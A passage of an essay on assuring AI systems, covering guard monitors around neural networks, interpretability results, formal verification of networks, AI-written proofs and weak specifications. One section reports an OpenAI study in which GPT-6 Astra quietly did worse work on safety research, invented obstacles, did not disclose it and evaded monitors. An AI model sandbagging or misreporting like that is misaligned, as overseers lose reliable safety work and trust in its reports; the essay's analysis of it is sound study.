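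In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby propose trusting the neural network as little as possible in dangerous applications. They agree with Boiten that nobody can understand a network well enough to rule out its faults in advance, so they would surround it with guards, simpler systems that monitor it and step in when it goes wrong. Some guards may use machine learning, but simpler guards monitor those, until the last layer is conventional software that engineers can check thoroughly. Engineers have long used similar methods to include bought-in software whose origins they could not examine.

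Suppose a network makes a dangerous error once in every thousand times it has to act, and its guard misses one in a thousand of those errors. A dangerous error then gets through about once in a million times. But if both depend on the same faulty camera, the guard may miss half the errors, and one gets through every two thousand times. The guard's benefit depends on it and the network failing in different circumstances.

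This is a serious problem for a self-driving car, because a guard that checks whether the road is clear also has to recognize other vehicles, which usually requires machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest combining different kinds of sensors and models, and dividing the conditions in which the car operates into small, well-defined sets. They admit that general-purpose AI is harder still. A guard can catch an error only if somebody has defined what counts as one, which is much easier for a car's distance from the vehicle in front than for a chatbot's advice. For general-purpose AI they rely more on recovering after a failure, and they accept that this is not enough where a failure would be irreversible.

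In these designs, engineers can still use Hoare's simple way to build the guard, though not the network. How much this helps depends on whether a simple guard can detect the failures that matter.

### Is understanding necessary?

In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, the computer scientist Joshua Kroll (2018) argues that no system is simply inscrutable, because people can always understand it at some level, through its design and aims or through its inputs, outputs and results. He adds that whoever deploys a system has decided it is fit for some use and should be able to justify that decision. He thinks systems often stay black boxes to the public because of who holds power over them, and that governments should not accept opacity as an excuse.

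This is a good argument about responsibility, and it is close to what St. Johnston told Hoare. A company that releases a network it cannot explain has chosen to do so. But blaming the company doesn't explain the network, and Kroll's higher-level understanding is mostly knowledge of what the system is for and how it has behaved so far. Boiten would say that this leaves us relying on testing again.

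Others doubt that people need to know how a system works before they use it. Alex John London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew its mechanism, and that researchers are still uncertain why lithium steadies patients' moods. He argues that doctors should care more about whether careful studies have shown an AI system to be accurate than about whether anyone can explain it.

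The comparison with drugs works best for a system with one narrow job, such as reading a particular kind of scan. Researchers can test it on patients like those it will serve and compare it with human doctors, who also make mistakes. The comparison works less well for a general-purpose model, because people use it for tasks that no trial covered and its developer may replace it within months, whereas an aspirin tablet stays the same after the trial. Drugs can also have dangers that go unnoticed at first. The sedative thalidomide seemed remarkably safe until doctors discovered that it caused severe birth defects when pregnant women took it.

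### What interpretability can explain

Interpretability researchers try to explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings. If they succeeded completely, they would remove the opacity and refute the third step in Boiten's argument, that networks have no meaningful parts.

Mechanistic interpretability has succeeded completely, or nearly so, on some very small networks. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied a network that had learned to add numbers modulo 113, as on a clock face with 113 hours. They found that it converted the numbers into rotations around a circle and combined the rotations, a method nobody had programmed into it. When they removed the parts that were important according to their explanation, the network got worse at the task, which is good evidence that the explanation was right.

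Results on large models are less complete. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. One of its examples traces how one of the company's models added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the rough sum while another calculated the last digit, 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, its reply described the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the one. So a model's explanation of how it reached a correct answer can be wrong.

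By late 2026 language models could do some of this work. Fowler describes an experiment in which Simon Willison took four simple networks, each trained to play a different game, and asked a language model to work out from the weights alone which game each one played. According to the title of Willison's follow-up post of 3 November 2026, a model running on his laptop could interpret weights too. This is close to Hoare's 2012 prediction that a computer would understand the details of a program that its owner cannot follow. But identifying the game a small network plays is much easier than showing that the network never makes a bad move.

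These findings show that Boiten's third step is too sweeping, because networks contain some structure that people can relate to the networks' behaviour. But the findings don't yet give engineers what he says is missing. An engineer who has explained one part of a network still cannot assume that the rest won't change how that part behaves, and most of a large model remains unexplained.

### A fault that monitors missed

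OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports a fault in GPT-6 Astra that was far from obvious. When staff used the model for some safety research, they noticed it abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles. They then gave it matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as research to make AI more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items in the tasks described as safety research and about 16% in the others, and it did not disclose that it was doing worse work. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

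This case, which OpenAI did not itself compare to Hoare's line, shows how a deficiency can escape inspection. The tasks were hard, and the model failed most of the items under either description, so a reviewer reading one poor attempt would have had little reason to suspect anything. The difference appeared only when researchers compared many attempts. If each item counts as an independent test, they would need roughly 490 items under each description for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size at the usual 5% significance level. They would run the comparison only if they already suspected that the description mattered.

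OpenAI found that the drop was associated with ethical doubts the model expressed, and thought that openly refusing many of the tasks would arguably have been right. The gap had grown during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had shown essentially no gap. But OpenAI could not find the exact cause, whereas Bloch could identify the line that broke binary search and replace it.

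## Whether formal verification can replace simplicity

A proof can cover a program that nobody can understand as a whole, so formal verification may offer an alternative to the simplicity Hoare demanded. How well this works for AI depends on what engineers want to verify. They can apply Hoare logic and its descendants directly to an ordinary program written by an AI, but a neural network needs other methods.

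### A network small enough to check by hand

To verify a network, engineers take it as training left it and try to prove that, for every input in some range, the output stays within some limits. The statement has the form of a Hoare triple, with the network in the place of the program. For example, this network has one input, x, which lies between 0 and 1, and two nodes:

```
y = max(0, 2x − 1) + max(0, 1 − 2x)
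```

Each node computes a number and outputs it if it is positive, or 0 otherwise. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5.

The quickest method is to bound each node separately. As x goes from 0 to 1, 2x − 1 goes from −1 to 1, so the first node outputs at most 1. The same is true of the second node, so y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too weak to prove anything about 1.5, because it doesn't account for both nodes receiving the same x, which means they can't both output 1 at once.

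Splitting the range at x = 0.5 solves the problem. Below 0.5, the first node outputs 0 and the second outputs at most 1. Above 0.5, it is the other way round. So y is at most 1 in each half, which proves the property. The true maximum is also 1, reached at x = 0 and x = 1.

Each node is either off (it outputs 0) or on, so every extra node can double the number of combinations to check. Ten nodes have up to 1,024 combinations, and 300 nodes have up to about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Many combinations never occur, such as both nodes being on in the example. But Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, note that verification is NP-complete for the most popular kinds of network and property. No known method solves such problems quickly in every case.

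Good tools therefore split as little as they can, by bounding each node with a sloping line instead of a fixed number. In the example, the first node never exceeds x and the second never exceeds 1 − x, so y is at most x + (1 − x) = 1 and no split is needed. In larger networks the first bounds are rarely tight enough, so the tools adjust the lines, split wherever the bounds are still too loose, and try again.

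### What the tools can prove

Researchers most often try to prove robustness, which means that a small change to the input cannot change the answer much. For a network that labels pictures, a robustness proof might show that changing the pixels by less than a certain amount will never make it stop recognizing a particular pedestrian. Manino and colleagues report that the best tools can check properties like this for networks of more than a million neurons (nodes), but that going beyond a few million is still difficult. Researchers have compared their tools every year since 2020 at the VNN-COMP competition, and some are now trying to extend the methods to language models.

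Some properties come from the job the network does. ACAS Xu, the oldest test case in the field, is a network that advises an aircraft on how to avoid another. It takes five measurements, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and gives one of five pieces of advice. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) explain in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that the engineers behind the collision-avoidance software wrote nine properties for it. One is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

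Engineers can prove that a whole system has a property without understanding its weights, provided that the system is small enough and they can state the property exactly. So Boiten was wrong to think that opacity leaves them with nothing but tests of the whole system.

The second condition is hard to meet even for pictures. Engineers want a network to behave well on realistic inputs, but in most cases nobody has a precise mathematical definition of one. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that the usual substitute is a small region around each example in the training data. A proof about those regions does not cover a pedestrian who looks unlike anyone in the training pictures.

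Even a simple property can become hard to read when written in a form the tools accept. Robustness takes one line of mathematics, but specifying it for a classifier of small images takes a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB, the standard language for these specifications. VNN-LIB also has no formal definition of what its statements mean. An engineer checking that a specification is right therefore has some of the trouble that Hoare had with PL/I.

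### Rounded arithmetic

Most of these proofs treat the network's numbers as exact, while computers round them. For example, SoftSign, a function that some networks use inside their nodes, divides x by |x| + 1. In exact arithmetic, a larger x always gives a larger result. But Manino and colleagues found that in the usual 32-bit arithmetic, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, while an input of about 15.000003 gives a smaller result, about 0.93749994. This happens because the computer rounds the denominator up.

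Bentley's proof of binary search failed because it ignored the limits of computer arithmetic, and many of the proofs that neural network verifiers produce are invalid for the same kind of reason. Each sum may be off only in the seventh decimal place, but a network does so many sums that the discrepancies become large enough to invalidate the proof.

The obvious remedy is to verify the code that runs, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tried this with eight leading general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of network code with known correct verdicts. On average, the tools gave the right verdict on 11% and the wrong one on 3%, so about one in five of their verdicts was wrong. The networks had at most about 170,000 weights, and the tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. The tools are improving unevenly, but for now engineers must choose between proofs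 about large idealized networks and proofs about small pieces of real ones.

### Properties that nobody can write down

Better tools would not settle what to prove, because there is no agreed formal specification of "is safe" or "does not deceive". Some researchers hope for "guaranteed safe AI", in which a proof would show that a system meets a formal safety specification. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a sceptical essay, compares this approach with the way structural engineers model the forces on a bridge, but says the safety specification goes far beyond anything in those methods.

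Honesty, for example, is hard to specify formally. "The model never outputs a false sentence" would require a formal account of which sentences are true. It would also forbid fiction, and it would still allow a model to mislead somebody with carefully chosen truths. A better definition would have to refer to what the model takes to be true and what the user will come to believe, and neither is a range of numbers at the network's output. OpenAI's case of GPT-6 Astra quietly doing worse work on safety research would be even harder to rule out, because the specification would have to define how well the model could have done.

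Interpretability might help here. If researchers could find the part of a network that represents what the model takes to be true, they could write a specification that compares it with what the model tells the user. But they would have to be sure they had found the right part. They would also need a better specification language, since VNN-LIB, as Cordeiro and colleagues describe it, cannot refer to neurons inside the network.

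Engineers can still prove narrower properties, for example that a network controlling a machine never commands more than a certain speed. But people cannot yet formally state the properties they care about most in a general-purpose chatbot.

### Proofs that AI writes

Ordinary software is much better suited to proof, and AI has greatly reduced the work involved. The traditional benchmark is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale (2025)* reports that the seL4 proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of code, or about 23 lines of proof per line of code.

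Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). A person reading one line a second without stopping would need nearly six years to read them all.

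The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source programs for crashes by running them on unusual inputs. Claude was asked to turn these tests into proofs. The proofs show that the compiled program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check, on every input under 64 megabytes. Rocq, a long-established proof checker, checked each proof.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 test programs that call the libraries, not everything the libraries can do. They assume a single thread, a fixed amount of memory, and a mathematical model of Linux on RISC-V, a type of processor much less common than the x86 chips in most PCs and servers. Claude also had to repair some of the code before it could prove anything. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику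 для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), it found and fixed hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed.

The seL4 project took twenty person-years and the newer one took a few weeks, but they proved different things. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires. Most of the new proofs show only that a program does not crash, so a library that returned nonsense for every input could pass. Still, the method is spreading to other machines and stronger properties. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers an entire x86 program running on Linux.

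In all these cases the AI wrote the proof, and people had written most of the software. But AI can write both. *Who Watches the Watchers* describes how ten AI agents built a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, and proved it correct.

The computer scientist Bertrand Meyer has argued for combining AI with formal proof. He thinks vibe coding is held back because people find it hard to specify what they want and AI models make things up. He would let the AI be inventive while people use formal specifications and proof tools to catch its mistakes. Kleppmann (2025) is more enthusiastic in *Prediction*, and would rather have AI-written code with a proof than handmade code with "all its artisanal bugs". He thinks an AI can make things up in a proof without doing harm, because the checker rejects any invalid step and the AI has to try again.

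Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, worries that AI agents "leave a hole in our understanding of the programs they write". A proof doesn't fill that hole, since the program's owner may understand it no better than before, but it does give the owner a reason to trust that the program has the properties in the specification.

### Where simplicity is still necessary

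Kleppmann's argument depends on the proof checker being correct. He says the checker is a small piece of code that has itself been verified, so it is virtually impossible to get a false proof past it. Hoare's simple way matters most in the checker, because a fault there could undermine millions of lines of proof. Keeping the checker simple is also worth the effort because one small checker can check proofs about any number of programs.

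The specification has to be right too, and Brooks had already called getting it right the hardest part of the work. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds separates the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and reality, and finds a substantial gap between each and the next. A proof closes only the gap between the specification and the implementation, so engineers also have to judge whether the mathematical model of the machine matches the real one. For instance, if the specification leaves out how long a program takes to reply, an attacker may be able to learn a secret by timing the replies.

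Formal verification can still leave a lot to read. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) report that their AI agents at Google DeepMind proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal, at the level of machine instructions. The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines and rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and definitions of how the processor behaves. People have to trust only those 26,000 lines and the checker, so they don't have to read the proofs. But 26,000 lines is about three times the length of the whole seL4 kernel, and few readers would call that much text obviously free of deficiencies.

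Anyone can understand the specification "the program does not crash", but it requires very little of the program. Hoare faced the same choice in 1980, when he told designers to accept limited objectives for the sake of simplicity. A program can be proved to meet its specification however complicated it is, but someone who wants a specification that is easy to check may have to prove less.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, agree that specification and modelling have become the bottleneck as proofs become easier to produce. They work for a company that sells this kind of expertise, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but good evidence supports it.

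### A sorting program that is proved and wrong

Suppose someone asks an AI for a program that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies only that each number in the output must be no smaller than the one before it. The AI writes a program that replaces every number with 0. Given 3, 1, 2, it returns 0, 0, 0, which is in order. The program is useless, but the proof that it meets the specification is valid, and the checker accepts it.

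The sorting specification is missing a requirement that the output contain the same items as the input. This requirement is easy to get wrong. If the specification requires only that the output have the same length as the input and that every item in it come from the input, a program given 3, 1, 2 could return 1, 1, 1. The specification has to require each number to appear exactly as many times in the output as in the input. With that condition added, it is correct, and still short enough for a careful reader to see that it is. The reader can ignore the program's sorting method, which may be very complicated.

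In practice, too, a wrong program can pass verification because its specification is too weak. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list, but whose specification accepts any answer that isn't negative. Given 5, 3, 7, the program returns 0, which meets the specification.

Vempaty and colleagues also reproduced another team's system for writing verified programs with AI and tried it on a set of simple coding tasks. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs didn't state what the result should be, so the verifier had checked only things like whether the program would stop. Only 1.9% had a proof tied to a separately defined specification. As Vempaty and colleagues point out, the original system was never meant to prove more than this, and a condition written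 directly into a program can be perfectly good. But it was misleading to sum up the results with the single word "verified".

Their own system ties every proof to a specification written by an AI agent. Even so, 11.5% of the verified programs on one set of tasks and 14.8% on another failed tests that the system had not been given. A wrong or incomplete specification is the most likely explanation for many of these failures, though some may have other causes. After Meyer's talk on AI and verification in May 2026, an audience member asked whether AI could draft formal specifications or had too little training data to do it well. Meyer included the question in *Questions and answers on AI and verification* (2026), among those he hoped to answer. The system's results suggest that AI can draft specifications, but that somebody should check them.

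Engineers can check a specification by testing it on wrong answers. An engineer can turn the sorting specification into a small program, give it the input 3, 1, 2 with the output 0, 0, 0, and see that it accepts them. This catches many mistakes with little effort. It is still testing, though, so Dijkstra's limit applies, and passing the tests doesn't show that the specification is free of mistakes.

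### When AI does the reviewing

AI also changes what counts as an obvious deficiency, because a model that can read the whole program closely many times may easily spot a fault that no human reader noticed. In October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws, in source code that anyone could already read, through audits that used OpenAI and Google models (*PHP rushes out emergency patches...*, The Next Web, October 2026).

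Slashdot's *Mythos Detected 23,000 Vulnerabilities Across 1,000 OSS Projects* reports Anthropic's figures for its Claude Mythos model. Outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of the 23,000 possible flaws and confirmed 1,726, about 91% of those reviewed.

A clean review is stronger evidence that a design is sound when reviewers miss fewer faults. In the earlier made-up example, a complicated design that passed review still had a 48.7% chance of containing a fault. If AI reviewers missed the fault in half of the faulty designs instead of 95%, that chance would fall to 33.3%. But nobody knows the real miss rate. The 91% figure measures how often the model was right when it reported a flaw, not how many flaws it missed.

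AI reviewers can also look for faults that a proof would miss because nobody wrote down the relevant rule. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) studies bugs that break a program's implicit rules but rarely cause the failures that automatic tools detect. It compares four ways of using language models to find such bugs, and the simplest methods worked best. But a model can guess an unwritten rule wrong, so somebody who knows what the program is for still has to decide whether it has found a bug.
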